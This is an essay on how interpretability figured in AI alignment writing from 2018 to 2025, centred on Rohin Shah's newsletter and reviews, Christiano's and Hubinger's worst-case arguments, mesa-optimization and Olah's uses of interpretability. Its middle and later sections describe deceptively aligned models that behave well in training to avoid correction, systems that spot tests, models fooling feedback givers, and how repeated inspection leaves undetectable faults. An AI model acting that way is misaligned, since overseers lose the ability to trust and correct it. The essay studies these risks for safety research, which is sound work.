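In July 2018 Shah summarised Filan's proposal for "mechanistic transparency", which was to turn all or part of a trained network into code or pseudocode that describes how it works. Developers could then read the code to check that the network was doing the right thing. Filan wanted this for safety, because developers could find and correct undesirable properties without running the system in a carefully sealed test environment. Shah wrote that he would be "really excited to see good work on this agenda". His stated reason was that it would be a big step forward for designing neural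 networks, which is a broader and milder benefit than the one Filan had in mind. The analysis of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues five years later is about the closest anyone has come to Filan's idea.

A proposal in the same issue shows why Filan's idea might be needed. One of the summer programme's participants suggested finding out what an agent intends by changing its circumstances and seeing whether it still pursues the same end. If someone blocks an ant's path to the sugar and the ant finds a way round, it was after the sugar. The hope was to do this with a superintelligent AI, but Shah objected that such a system could work out that it was being tested and respond as expected. That objection is the main argument for looking inside an agent, yet Shah didn't mention Filan's proposal there, and the two items appeared under different headings.

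In November 2018 Shah reviewed the DeepMind agenda as a highlight. His summary covers the learned reward, the recursive use of assistants and the research challenges, but omits the discussion of how to establish trust in a finished agent, where Leike and colleagues had put interpretability. They also hoped that a separate reward model would be easier to understand. Shah agreed that a specification of "what to do" would probably be easier to inspect than learned behaviour, but he called this and other advantages of the separation "fairly speculative". He also disliked reward functions because people find them so unintuitive to work with. If he was right, being able to inspect one would help its users less than Leike and colleagues hoped.

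Shah came closest to depending on interpretability elsewhere in the same issue, in a comment on Christiano's approval-directed agents. He thought the overseer of such an agent might need to be only slightly smarter than the agent, since the overseer could notice and correct mistakes as they happened. Developers could then start with a human overseer and a weak agent, and strengthen both together. He added in parentheses that this assumed a solution to the informed oversight problem, so that the agent had no information hidden from its overseer. Taylor and colleagues had named more transparent systems as a first step toward such a solution. Shah's optimism therefore depended on solving a problem that interpretability might help solve, though a count of the entries under "Interpretability" would miss this remark.

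Shah was also interested in controlling an agent's reasoning through training. In December 2018 he wrote about Factored Cognition, a project in which the research organisation Ought studied whether people can solve hard problems by breaking them into small pieces for other people to solve. If they can, developers could train an AI system to imitate the individual steps as well as produce good answers. Shah wrote that this would let them control the decision-making process, which "is what determines whether the AI system is aligned or not". Leike and colleagues had defined alignment by behaviour alone. On Shah's account the process inside the system also matters a great deal, but developers should shape it by supervising the steps during training rather than by examining the network afterwards.

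In April 2019, Ngo reviewed *Attention is not Explanation*, by Sarthak Jain and a co-author. Many language models use attention, a mechanism that gives each word in a passage a weight and combines information from the words in proportion to the weights. Researchers had treated a high weight as a sign that a word mattered to the model's output. But the paper reported that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that it was often possible to find completely different weights that led to the same output.

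Ngo liked the investigation of attention weights but found its conclusions unconvincing. He thought it didn't matter that meaningless weights could produce the same answer, as long as the weights the model had actually learned were interpretable. He also thought a weak correlation with other measures might mean that attention was worse than they were, or better, or useful for something else. This second point is fair, because nobody knew which measure was right. His first point is weaker. If very different weights would have given the same answer, the learned weights can't be the whole reason for it, and a person who read them as the reason would be misled. Atrey and colleagues' experiments on saliency maps, from the same year, found a similar gap between what the maps suggest and what affects an agent's choices. Ngo treated this as a question about how to interpret models and didn't bring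 up safety.

Issue 53 also mentioned interpretability in passing. Evan Hubinger had proposed adding an adversary to iterated amplification, which breaks a question into sub-questions. The adversary would predict which sub-question the system was likely to get wrong, so that a person would need to check only that one. Shah noted in his summary that the adversary could also help with interpretability by pointing reviewers to the weak spots behind any answer. In his accompanying opinion, he discussed the mathematics but not this use.

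One of that issue's highlights, by contrast, was about why neural networks work. Lilian Weng had reproduced several experiments, including one that reset a single layer of a trained network to its values before training. Resetting a later layer made little difference, but resetting an early one hurt performance substantially. Shah wrote that he had predicted the opposite. He called himself "very interested in this problem", so his sparse coverage of interpretability wasn't due to a lack of curiosity about how networks work.

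Shah returned to Filan's ideas in 2020, after Filan had made the case in more detail. Filan now argued that it might be enough to detect before deployment whether a system would cause bad outcomes, and that this required a mechanistic understanding of the system and theory for judging whether what it revealed was safe. In his draft opinion, Shah agreed that analysing neural networks was useful and deserved more work, but he broadly disagreed with Filan about how it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The two opinions on Filan suggest that Shah valued the research throughout but did not see it as what would make AGI safe. In a later draft on another post about transparency, he gave a more everyday reason for wanting transparency, that it would probably make a "right to an explanation" possible.

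### What a heading shows

Shah used categories partly to break up what he called a giant wall of text, and said they made intuitive sense to him. They show what he thought each paper was mainly about. In the July 2018 issue, he put interpretability under technical AI alignment and adversarial examples under "Near-term concerns", so he evidently considered interpretability relevant to advanced AI and not only to the products of 2018. Everitt and colleagues had been less definite two months earlier, when they listed intelligibility among AGI's problems without explaining how solving it would make an AGI safer.

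The order of the headings is less informative. In July 2018, agent foundations came before interpretability, even though Shah often left agent foundations out because he found it difficult.

A paper's category can also hide its connection with interpretability. Filan's proposal was the most ambitious work on understanding networks in that issue, but Shah filed it under "Technical agendas and prioritization", presumably because it was a research plan rather than a result. Counting July 2018 papers by heading would include two that he didn't comment on and miss the one he was excited about. In his review of 2018 and 2019, published in early 2020, Shah could say which topics he thought important without sorting papers each week.

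### The overview of 2021

By April 2021 Shah worked at DeepMind, though he told readers that the newsletter gave only his personal views. The highlight of issue 147 was an overview of interpretability research by Peter Hase and Owen Shen, who had summarised 70 papers and linked to about 90 more. Shah described it as roughly three months' worth of newsletters on a single topic. A reader who had relied only on the newsletter's earlier coverage would have missed most of a large literature.

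Hase and Shen thought the field's concepts had become much clearer. Researchers now distinguished between an explanation that sounds plausible to people and one that is faithful to what the model computes, a difference that Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definition had left open. Hase and Shen saw clear progress in methods for:

- identifying the concepts that certain neurons represent;
- finding a small set of input features that accounts for most of an output;
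- finding a change to the input that would produce a requested prediction;
- tracing a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it;
- generating explanations in words that are somewhat informative about the model's reasoning;
- building models that are easier to understand from the start and still perform fairly well.

Shah had left the last of these out of his draft, and added it after Shen pointed out the omission in a comment.

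They also described a scattered field. There were so many proposals for evaluating explanations that researchers often couldn't tell which methods to compare a new one with. Papers from computer vision, language processing and general machine learning conferences formed three groups that mostly did not cite each other, and researchers kept reinventing each other's methods.

Shah called the overview "great" and recommended it, especially to people who like summaries. He did not say whether he thought any of the progress had made advanced AI safer.

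The same issue had three more papers about the insides of trained networks, all of which Shah filed under "Deep learning" in the section "Other progress in AI". One, by Chelsea Voss and others, looked at networks whose early layers are split into parallel branches. In the image classifier AlexNet, one branch tended to learn detectors for black-and-white edges and the other detectors for colour, and the same division appeared when researchers retrained the network, even on different photographs. Shah was convinced by the explanation that networks group related features together anyway and the branches only make this visible. He compared the grouping to putting related jobs in the same department so that departments need to communicate less.

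Another, on a feature called weight banding, found that in several image classifiers the final-layer neurons are very sensitive to how high something is in the image and insensitive to its horizontal position. When the researchers trained a network on images rotated by 90 degrees, the pattern rotated too.

The third was by Filan, Stephen Casper and others. They divided each network's neurons into groups so that most of the connection strength lay within groups, and tested whether trained networks divide more cleanly than expected by chance. Fully connected networks did, while results for the convolutional networks used on images were mixed. The newsletter's reviewer, Zach, thought the experiments were well designed but gave less weight to the strongest result, which came from networks pruned of their less important connections, because he suspected that pruning by itself makes a network look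 more clustered. One of the researchers replied that sparse networks needn't cluster, and that theirs clustered more than the same pruned networks with their weights shuffled. Shah wanted to know whether larger models trained on more realistic data would be more modular, and whether training on random labels would make a network less so. He didn't connect these questions with alignment, although Filan had argued since 2018 that understanding a network's parts could let developers catch a dangerous system before deploying it.

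## What did the yearly reviews and overviews say about interpretability?

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020, summarises two years of public work on alignment. It draws on about 500 articles and links to more than 300 of them. The long version has a section on interpretability, but it is only about 190 words out of 8,300 and names one paper. The short version has 49 words on interpretability out of about 1,600.

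### A subject the reviewers had not followed

In the preamble, Shah lists interpretability among several areas "relevant to AI alignment" that he had "barely touched on", along with uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy (establishing that self-driving cars and similar machines are safe). He says this was mainly because he hadn't been following these fields and couldn't have written a good summary. Under the interpretability heading he repeats that he hadn't kept up and suggests that readers start with a paper on activation atlases. Activation atlases extend the pictures in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* by averaging a classifier's activations over many images and arranging the results as a map of what the network can detect.

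Lack of familiarity doesn't fully explain how little Shah wrote about interpretability, because he wrote more about other subjects he knew poorly. Adversarial examples, from the same list, got about 300 words, although he says there that he is no expert and hadn't read the "huge mountains of work" from the past year. He didn't follow decision theory closely either, but he listed posts on it under nine short descriptions. One likely reason is that decision theorists, unlike most interpretability researchers, argued on the forums that Shah searched every week for the newsletter, so he could at least list their posts.

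Shah also skipped papers that mainly improved a score on some measure. This rule can't have excluded much interpretability research, since work like TCAV offered new ways to examine a network rather than higher scores.

Shah says that most of the articles in the review had already appeared in the newsletter, so the review has the same thin coverage and isn't an independent second opinion. He also thanks Tom Everitt, lead author on the 2018 literature review, and Jan Leike, lead author on the DeepMind agenda, for their help.

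Shah points his readers to another yearly survey, a guide for donors that compares the output of AI safety organisations with their budgets. Its 2019 edition tags papers with 19 topics, from decision theory to careers, none of which is interpretability. The 2018 edition covers three papers from Google Brain, where much of the best-known interpretability work was going on, and all three are about adversarial examples. When a reader asked why it had left out Distill, the online journal that published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the guide's author replied that there was no principle behind the omission. The author said the subject wasn't really their field and they had run out of time, especially for work from organisations that don't take donations.

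That guide does contain one opinion related to interpretability. Reviewing a paper about models that explain their decisions, the author thought accountability was a fairly unimportant reason for wanting explanations, and saw more promise in using the same mathematics to learn what people value. It otherwise doesn't discuss interpretability, as one would expect from a guide for donors, since someone with a few thousand dollars couldn't usefully give them to Google.

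### Knowing whatever the model knows

Where Shah placed interpretability in his review is more informative than the length he gave it. He put it beside universality, a property that some researchers hoped a very capable overseer would have. He describes the review as a graph in which lines join closely related articles, and he ordered the sections to bring out the connections that struck him most, so the order shows that he thought the two topics belonged together. It doesn't show that he ranked interpretability below the topics that precede it, because he warns that the order is "very much not a reflection" of what he considers most important.

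The overseer in question comes from Christiano's iterated amplification, which works like this:

1. Start with an agent that people trust, such as a person.
2. Train a fast model to imitate that agent. This step, called distillation, usually loses some ability.
3. Let a person answer harder questions by splitting them into sub-questions and putting these to many copies of the fast model. This step, called amplification, gains ability but is slow.
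4. Train a new fast model to imitate the whole arrangement, and repeat.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah illustrated these steps with numbers. Distilling an agent at capability level five might produce a fast model at level four. Amplification would raise that to eight, and the next distillation would lower it to seven.

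After many rounds, the model should approximate the answers of a tree of people, each of whom thinks about a question for a short time and passes the harder parts down to others. If each person asks three sub-questions, a tree with ten levels below the top contains 88,573 people, and one with twenty contains more than five billion. Nobody would ever assemble such a tree, but it gives training an ideal to aim at. Supporters hope the tree would be safe because everyone in it reasons in ordinary human ways.

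A safe overseer doesn't guarantee a safe model, because the model may have information that the overseer lacks. Suppose a model designs a factory, and its calculations imply that a by-product will poison the river in ten years, but nothing in the plans shows this. The plans look good, so the overseer rewards them, and training makes the model more likely to propose such factories.

Universality would close this gap. As Shah states it, the tree "knows" any fact that a sufficiently smaller computation "knows". The model is far smaller than the tree, so the tree would "know" about the river and rate the plans lower. Taylor and colleagues wanted something similar from informed oversight.

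Shah puts "knows" in quotation marks, and it is hard to say what a network knows. The network that reads handwritten digits contains 23,860 numbers and no statements, so someone has to decide what would count as its knowing that a 7 has a bar across the top. Researchers call the formal version of the idea "ascription universality", presumably because someone has to ascribe beliefs to a computation before comparing them with the tree's. They had applied it to several problems, including the worry that a harmful optimiser might arise inside the tree. Shah notes that the property has to hold for the entire training process. A complete explanation of the finished network would therefore not be enough.

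The main doubt about the tree, whether people can do every hard task by splitting it into small pieces, also applies to universality. In the podcast, Shah gives the example of the last problem in a differential geometry textbook. Nobody in the tree knows the subject, and each person has ten minutes, too little time to read the book. If solving the problem requires holding much of the subject in mind at once, adding more people may not help. A trained model could then understand something that no combination of ten-minute answers contains.

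Shah reports one reply, that people in the tree may use a heuristic "just because it works", which would let them borrow whatever tricks other systems have found. This defends the tree's ability better than its universality, because someone who uses a trick without understanding it doesn't know what the trick responds to, and that may be what the overseer needs to know.

Shah opens the interpretability section with the aim to "know everything the model knows", which he says would make it "very useful" to look inside models and understand what they are doing. He gives a second reason from earlier in the review. Developers want a guarantee that an agent will always be corrigible, meaning that it doesn't try to deceive its overseers and lets them correct it or shut it down. One proposal is to train an adversary to search for situations in which the agent would stop being corrigible, using interpretability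 tools to see what the agent is thinking. Shah then lists other uses, but doubts that the tools would work on a model that was already deceptive.

"Very useful" is weaker than "necessary". The argument for amplification needs universality, and interpretability is one way to get it, but Shah doesn't say whether a tree could be universal without interpretability tools. Perhaps a large enough overseer could work out what a model had learned by reasoning from the same training data. If it couldn't, everything that depends on universality would also depend on someone being able to interpret the model.

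### Sorting by problem or by method

Several overviews of the time sorted the field by problem. In October 2019, Christiano published a talk that divides the task of making AI beneficial into a tree of sub-problems, focusing mostly on alignment. Jacob Steinhardt's overview from the same month covers the technical problems that researchers have to solve to align AI systems. Interpretability is a method that bears on several problems, so it has no obvious place in such a scheme and tends to appear under whichever problem the writer connects it with. Everitt and colleagues avoided this in 2018 by treating the difficulty of understanding an agent as a problem in its own right.

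Shah admits that AI safety work is "hard to cluster" and recommends reading the long version without paying too much attention to its hierarchy. One argument for understanding AI systems appears far from the interpretability heading, in a discussion of how soon advanced AI might arrive. Shah reports that researchers don't understand what they build because they try things until something works. Reorienting the field toward understanding could make researchers' design decisions more deliberate and aligned AI more likely. This argument is broader than the one about universality and doesn't depend on amplification.

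A topic's inclusion in an overview also doesn't mean that the writer thought it important. Steinhardt said he had included many topics that didn't excite him personally, because other people were excited about them and their reasons seemed defensible.

### Little to report, and a warning

Shah discussed interpretability second to last among the approaches he covered in the Future of Life Institute podcast, and he spent about 290 words on it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* was one of eight items on the episode's reading list. He said he didn't have much to say because there was "tons and tons" of technical research on interpretability, but not much of it took the perspective of alignment. This fits his explanation in the review nine months later, because if few papers in a large literature addressed alignment, he had little reason to follow it closely.

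Shah also didn't think much of the results. When the host, Lucas Perry, suggested that the interpretability of neural networks was "basically" nowhere, Shah agreed. He mentioned saliency maps, pictures of the features that networks detect, and models that "hallucinate explanations post hoc", and said that none of them seemed especially good, though some gave more insight than people had before. Only a few months earlier, Leike and colleagues had found reason for optimism in much the same techniques. Atrey and colleagues' experiments later in 2019 supported Shah's caution about saliency maps.

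Shah used most of his 290 words to warn about how developers might use interpretability. They might inspect a system, discover that it makes decisions for the wrong reasons, fix it, and repeat this until the tools find no more faults. He argued that this amounts to training the system not to have faults that the tools can detect. The faults they can't detect remain, and a system with so many visible faults probably has hidden ones too. He would be "pretty pessimistic" about a system in which interpretability had already turned up 10 or 20 errors.

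If a system has 40 faults and the tools can detect half of them, the developers will fix 20 and get a clean report with 20 faults left. A system that never had any faults would also get a clean report. The two cases differ in their inspection history, so an outsider deciding whether to trust the system would need to know how many attempts it took to pass, which a safety certificate containing only the final result would omit.

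Olah and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model might learn to fool people who gave it feedback on its reasons. In Shah's version, the tools don't need to be part of the training signal, because the developers do the selecting by hand. Keeping interpretability out of the reward function is therefore not enough to keep the tools trustworthy. Developers could hold some tools back for a final inspection, much as Leike and colleagues proposed that a third party keep a test suite secret, but they could use those tools only once or twice before the same problem returned.

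The warning matters less when people have already seen a failure and want to know its cause, a kind of debugging that the 2025 Google DeepMind paper lists among the uses of interpretability. In these cases, the system's behaviour provides the evidence both that something is wrong and that a fix has worked.

Interpretability came up again when Shah described Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's forecast that many limited systems working together, rather than one general agent, will do the work of advanced AI. People could then watch which services communicate. If the service running a paperclip company contacted one for synthetic biology, someone could ask why. Perry wondered whether developers could build similar points for inspection into a single agent. Shah thought not, because even if they knew where some information would flow in a network trained as a whole, they couldn't easily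 read it and work out what the system was doing. So he treated the lack of interpretability as a fixed limitation of such agents and a point in favour of a different design.

At the end of the interview, Perry asked Shah how he felt about all these approaches together. Shah said he was optimistic compared with others in the field, more because of his view of the strategic situation than because of the technical research. He thought that people could convince others that the problem was important and coordinate to invest in safety. He also put less weight than many colleagues on the idea that advanced AI would single-mindedly pursue a long-term goal. Promising technical approaches made him somewhat more optimistic, but he didn't single out interpretability.

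### Fourteen agendas in 2025

The 2025 Shallow Review sorts AI safety research into agendas and counts the papers in each. One of its top-level categories, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, contains 14 agendas with a total of 202 papers.

| Agenda | Papers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 | Split activations into features with one meaning each |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | Recover the algorithm that a network's parts carry out |
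| Other interpretability | 19 | Various |
| Activation engineering | 15 | Steer behaviour by changing activations |
| Learning dynamics | 14 | Find sudden changes during training |
| Representation structure | 13 | Find simple patterns in how models represent things |
| Data attribution | 12 | Trace behaviour to particular training examples |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 | Detect when a model is lying |
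| Monitoring concepts | 11 | Find internal signs of things like deception, and use them in audits |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | Read what a model believes even when its output is false |
| Model diffing | 9 | Find what fine-tuning changed |
| Human inductive biases | 6 | Connect AI systems with human brains and learning |
| Causal abstractions | 3 | Check that a network implements a particular algorithm |
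| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | Use simple tools on concrete safety problems |

Comparing these 202 papers with the single paper in Shah's section exaggerates the change. A large literature existed in 2020, as Hase and Shen's overview showed the next year, but Shah hadn't followed it. Much of the difference is also due to purpose, since Shah was writing a readable account of ideas and the Shallow Review was compiled as a catalogue.

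The boundaries also moved. The compilers say the section "isn't very conceptually clean". Its lie detectors include black-box ones, which don't look inside the model, and some of its papers compare AI systems with brains. Shah's review files research on how networks learn under progress in AI. This includes double descent, in which a network's performance gets worse and then better again as it grows. It also includes the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task almost as well by itself. Both would fit reasonably well under learning dynamics in 2025.

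The list of agendas is better evidence of change than the total. One agenda, extracting latent knowledge, takes up the question behind universality, which is how an overseer could find out what a model knows when its output doesn't reveal it. In Shah's review this was a theoretical hope about a tree of people, and by 2025 it was an agenda with nine papers. Shah also thought interpretability tools might help to prevent deception but probably couldn't detect it, and by 2025 there were deception detectors.

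Safety purposes still define only a minority of the work. The agendas for lie detection, monitoring, latent knowledge and pragmatic interpretability account for 34 of the 202 papers, while sparse coding and reverse engineering account for 77. Researchers in those last two agendas may well want safer AI, but their immediate aim is to explain how networks compute.

The counts also don't show how much depends on the research. In the same year, Google DeepMind still classed interpretability as an enabler of other approaches, so an area can have a large literature while playing a supporting role.

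## Which arguments of 2018 and 2019 made interpretability necessary rather than helpful?

Shah's review relays other people's suggestion that an adversary with interpretability tools might help to keep an agent corrigible. Paul Christiano had laid out much of the reasoning in a post of February 2018, and Evan Hubinger developed it in 2019 while doing research at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor. Both wanted some guarantee that a powerful system would never do anything catastrophic, not just good behaviour on average. Hubinger concluded that this guarantee would be very hard to get without looking inside the system.

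### The case in six steps

The strongest argument for treating interpretability as core combines their work:

1. Training adjusts a model until it does well in the situations it meets during training. This gives good average behaviour in situations like those.
2. A powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage, so a single failure might be too many, however good the average.
3. Testers can't try every situation the system will meet after release, and they can't even construct some of them in advance.
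4. Training might produce a model that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well in training for a reason that won't hold later.
5. Evidence that this won't happen therefore has to come from something besides watching the model behave.
6. A mathematical proof would be enough, but it requires a formal definition of unacceptable behaviour, which nobody knows how to write. That leaves looking inside the model.

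The first two steps are fairly uncontroversial. The third is stronger than it may seem, as a simple model in Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) helps to show. Suppose a system has some fixed but unknown chance of behaving acceptably at each step, and its developers start out thinking that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They then watch it for *m* steps and see no failures. The probability of at least one failure in the next *n* steps is

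*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

After a million training steps without a failure, a system has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in a million steps of use, and about a 1% chance in 10,000 steps. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, since developers would normally expect failures to be rarer. But the calculation also assumes that the situations in use come from the same source as those in training. It would be worthless for a system that looked for differences between the two and changed its behaviour when it found one.

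Christiano gave a different illustration, in which finding a system's *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. A year of searching would find 23 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so some failures that developers can't find will happen anyway.

Christiano narrowed the problem by setting aside benign failures, which come from ordinary incompetence, as when a system misreads a date and books the wrong flight. He wanted to rule out malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something its users would reject. He admitted that the line is sometimes blurred, since a system that estimates people's preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for the best way to satisfy that mistaken estimate could do a lot of damage. He also assumed an overseer considerably smarter than the model, which he hoped iterated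 amplification would provide. Such an overseer could recognise a malign failure, so developers would need to find a model that never produced anything the overseer would call catastrophic. Christiano thought the difficulty of finding such a model was among the likeliest reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might prove impossible.

### Helping an adversary find failures

Christiano discussed adversarial training, formal verification and transparency. He was optimistic that verification could be useful even without a complete specification, but he didn't think any of his ideas for working without one was satisfactory alone.

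In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or model) searches for inputs that make the system fail, but it will miss some of them. One remedy is to use interpretability to give the adversary more information about the system. Suppose a model that approves expense claims has learned to be less strict with claims that seem to come from the chief executive. An adversary writing claims at random might never discover this, but one who could see that part of the network responds to signs of seniority and makes the model less strict would know what kind of claim to write.

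*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested a modest version of this. The researchers had a language model continue stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. They then paid people to write passages in which the classifier would miss an injury. Some had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The tool cut the average time to find a failure from 20 minutes to 13. After adversarial training, people needed 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it.

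The experiment supports Christiano's expectation that information about a model makes the adversary's job easier. It also shows that adversarial training was far from giving a guarantee, since one person could still find a failure in under half an hour. The task was much easier than Christiano's, because anyone can tell whether a character in a story has been hurt.

Christiano's third technique, transparency, meant looking inside the model during training to see "what it's thinking". He illustrated it with aliens who evolve humans in a simulation to do mathematics for them. From behavioural tests alone, the aliens might conclude that the humans always solve whatever problem they receive. But if the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

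Christiano thought inspection would find malign failures more easily than benign ones. Only training makes the model intelligent, so any part of the network that can do something clever must have been active during training. A malign failure uses that cleverness, so the relevant part should already be running, harmlessly, on the training data. Inspectors could therefore study the model on data they have, without needing to imagine every future situation. Christiano called the argument "extremely subtle". When a commenter took him to be assuming that models can't cope with anything outside their training data, he replied that he was claiming only that the intelligent parts must have done something useful in training.

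The same commenter thought that transparency would add safety but not guarantee it, because nobody could be sure that the tools revealed every way of failing in a form people would understand. Christiano also saw a risk in using transparency to fix models. If developers keep using their tools to find failures and train them away, they may be left with only the failures they can't understand, the problem Shah described in his 2019 interview. Christiano advised developers who were at all unsure of their methods to treat one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

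Christiano's account depends on good worst-case performance, and treats interpretability as one of several ways to get it. He considered interpretability, adversarial training and verification complementary, but if the other two had worked well enough together, he could have done without interpretability.

### A model that learned the wrong goal

In June 2019 Hubinger and four colleagues published the main theoretical paper on the fourth step, in which a model behaves well in training for the wrong reason. They call a system an "optimizer" if it searches through possibilities for ones that do well by some objective. A training program is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that earn a high score. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, if it chooses its actions by searching through possible plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Nobody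 writes down its objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019) splits alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a training objective that reflects what people want. Inner alignment is making sure that a learned optimizer pursues that objective and not a different one that gave the same results during training.

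For example, suppose developers train a robot on 10,000 mazes and reward it for reaching the exit, which always has a green mat in front of it. Training could produce a robot that plans a route to the exit, or one that plans a route to the nearest green object. Both would make the same moves in all 10,000 mazes and get the same rewards, so the rewards do not favor the first. The developers test the robot on 1,000 mazes they held back, but these have green mats too, so either robot would pass. They then put the robot to work in an office building where the exits have no mats and a storeroom has a green carpet. If the robot learned to seek green objects, it plans an efficient route to the storeroom.

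The robot still plans well in the new building but has the wrong destination. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this "capability generalization without objective generalization". It is potentially worse than incompetence, because a more capable system pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

Better rewards would not have prevented this, since the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted. DeepMind's agenda lists a similar problem as the reward-result gap, and its remedies include adversarial training. An adversary who thought of colour could move the mats and expose the fault in one test. But many features occur together in training, and the adversary has to think of the right one. Someone who could read the robot's objective in its network would see "green" without having to guess.

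Hubinger and his co-authors were more worried about a learned optimizer that knows something about its own training. Such a model might behave as its trainers want despite having a conflicting objective, because otherwise training would change it. They called this deceptive alignment. The model would do well on behavioural tests, but the results would be no evidence of how it would behave after training. In 2019 this was a theoretical possibility, and Hubinger acknowledged that many questions about inner alignment were open and that experiments would help.

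### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger's proposal starts from Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour. The standard has to be strict enough that people can be happy with a model that always meets it and does well on average, but easy enough that requiring it doesn't make training much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful.

Ordinary adversarial training can't guarantee acceptable behaviour because the adversary has to produce the input that makes the model fail. For example, nobody can produce a genuine newspaper from ten years in the future, but a model still in use by then might behave differently when it read one. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe such an input instead of producing it. The description, or pseudo-input, could be "an input that contains a newspaper from ten years in the future", but not "an input that would make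 the model do something terrible", because a model can't reasonably avoid failing on a situation defined by its failure.

Hubinger replaced this rule with probabilities. If α is a description of some class of situations, the chance of unacceptable behaviour in use is approximately

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α).

Suppose one request in 1,000 claims to come from the system's developers, and the model would behave unacceptably in response to 20% of these. The product is one in 5,000. Suppose also that one request in ten involves money, and the model would behave unacceptably in response to 0.01% of these. That product is one in 100,000, so the adversary should report the first description. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, rare and far-fetched situations count for little, and no rule is needed to exclude any description.

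The training procedure has these parts:

1. The model trains on its ordinary task.
2. An adversary looks for the description that gives the largest product.
3. An overseer estimates both probabilities. The overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult many copies of it.
4. The estimated chance of unacceptable behaviour counts against the model in training.

The overseer can estimate how common a situation is from general knowledge. But if nobody can produce the situation, the overseer can't observe what the model would do in it and has to work this out from how the model makes decisions, which makes interpretability necessary.

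Of the several conditions Hubinger lists for the scheme to succeed, he considers the most critical to be that a model exists that is capable, acceptable, reasonably easy for training to find, and transparent enough for the overseer to be confident that it is acceptable. He calls transparency "the core problem". He argues that the proposal should mostly work, with a few caveats, given a good enough transparency method, but has "little chance of working" without one.

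He also listed what the overseer would need to see:

- what the model knows about the world, including knowledge that doesn't show in its answers;
- which factors most affect its decisions;
- what it would do in situations that nobody can construct;
- what objective it is pursuing, if it is searching for plans.

Developers could get this by inspecting the trained model, by rewarding transparency during training, or by designing the network to be easier to read. Hubinger expected to need some combination of the three. In one scheme, the designers would give the network separate parts for its picture of the world, its search procedure and its objective. Inspectors would then check that the other parts contained none of the objective, and read the part that did. In the maze robot, they would find that the part that scores destinations gives green things high scores.

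A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter agreed that an adversary would need transparency but was less certain that developers must split a model into these particular parts. Others could reasonably reject the demand for a guarantee. A participant in another forum discussion thought transparency was unlikely to satisfy anyone who wanted a proof of safety, but was an obvious engineering practice if AI improved gradually. Interpretability would then be one of several good tools, along with having people attack the system to find its weaknesses.

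### Four uses from an interpretability researcher

Christiano and Hubinger turned to interpretability because they needed it. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity team and had co-written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, had been doing the research for years. In November 2019 Hubinger wrote up his conversations with Olah as *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that it was his own interpretation of what Olah thought. The post lists four uses of interpretability, in Olah's order of importance.

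The most important argument was that interpretability lets developers audit a system before releasing it. They can examine what it has learned, and if it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they can discard it and try again. Olah called this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. He wanted audits to find problems reliably rather than by luck, and ideally developers would run them throughout the development of more capable systems. His team measured its progress with a game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors.

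The second argument was that if researchers understood why their models work, they could design them deliberately and have a better idea of how they might fail. Machine learning researchers mostly improve their systems by trying things and keeping whatever raises the score. Olah also expected standards to change. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but someone who has seen engineers analyse a bridge will notice when nobody has done so.

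The third use was feedback on process, which Olah and his co-authors had proposed in 2018. He compared it to teachers asking students to show their work. Hubinger thought this could help considerably with informed oversight. Olah's team was also working on ways to compare two models and list the differences in the concepts they use, which could let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. However, a model might still learn to fool the people giving the feedback.

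The last use was an alternative to building agents. Developers would train a model only to predict data, then study its insides to learn what it had discovered about the world. People would make the decisions. Olah called this microscope AI, a term Nick Cammarata coined. People use Google Translate for its output, whereas a microscope version would let them examine everything it has implicitly learned about languages. One reader thought this approach was safer because such a model doesn't consider the consequences of its own outputs, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone.

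These uses depend on interpretability to different degrees. Microscope AI is impossible without it, because the model's knowledge would be useless to anyone who couldn't read it. Yet Olah put microscope AI last, since he agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. He kept some hope that the field might change direction, and Hubinger thought that a group of developers with a large lead might be able to use microscopes for quite some time. Deliberate design would make safety easier, but developers could build a safe system by other means. Feedback on process supplements feedback on results, and it matters more when more is hidden in the results.

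Auditing is the hardest to classify. An audit is a second check if ordinary tests would have caught the same faults, but it is necessary if they would have missed them, because the developers then have no other grounds for releasing the system. The maze robot falls somewhere between these cases, because a test could expose it by luck.

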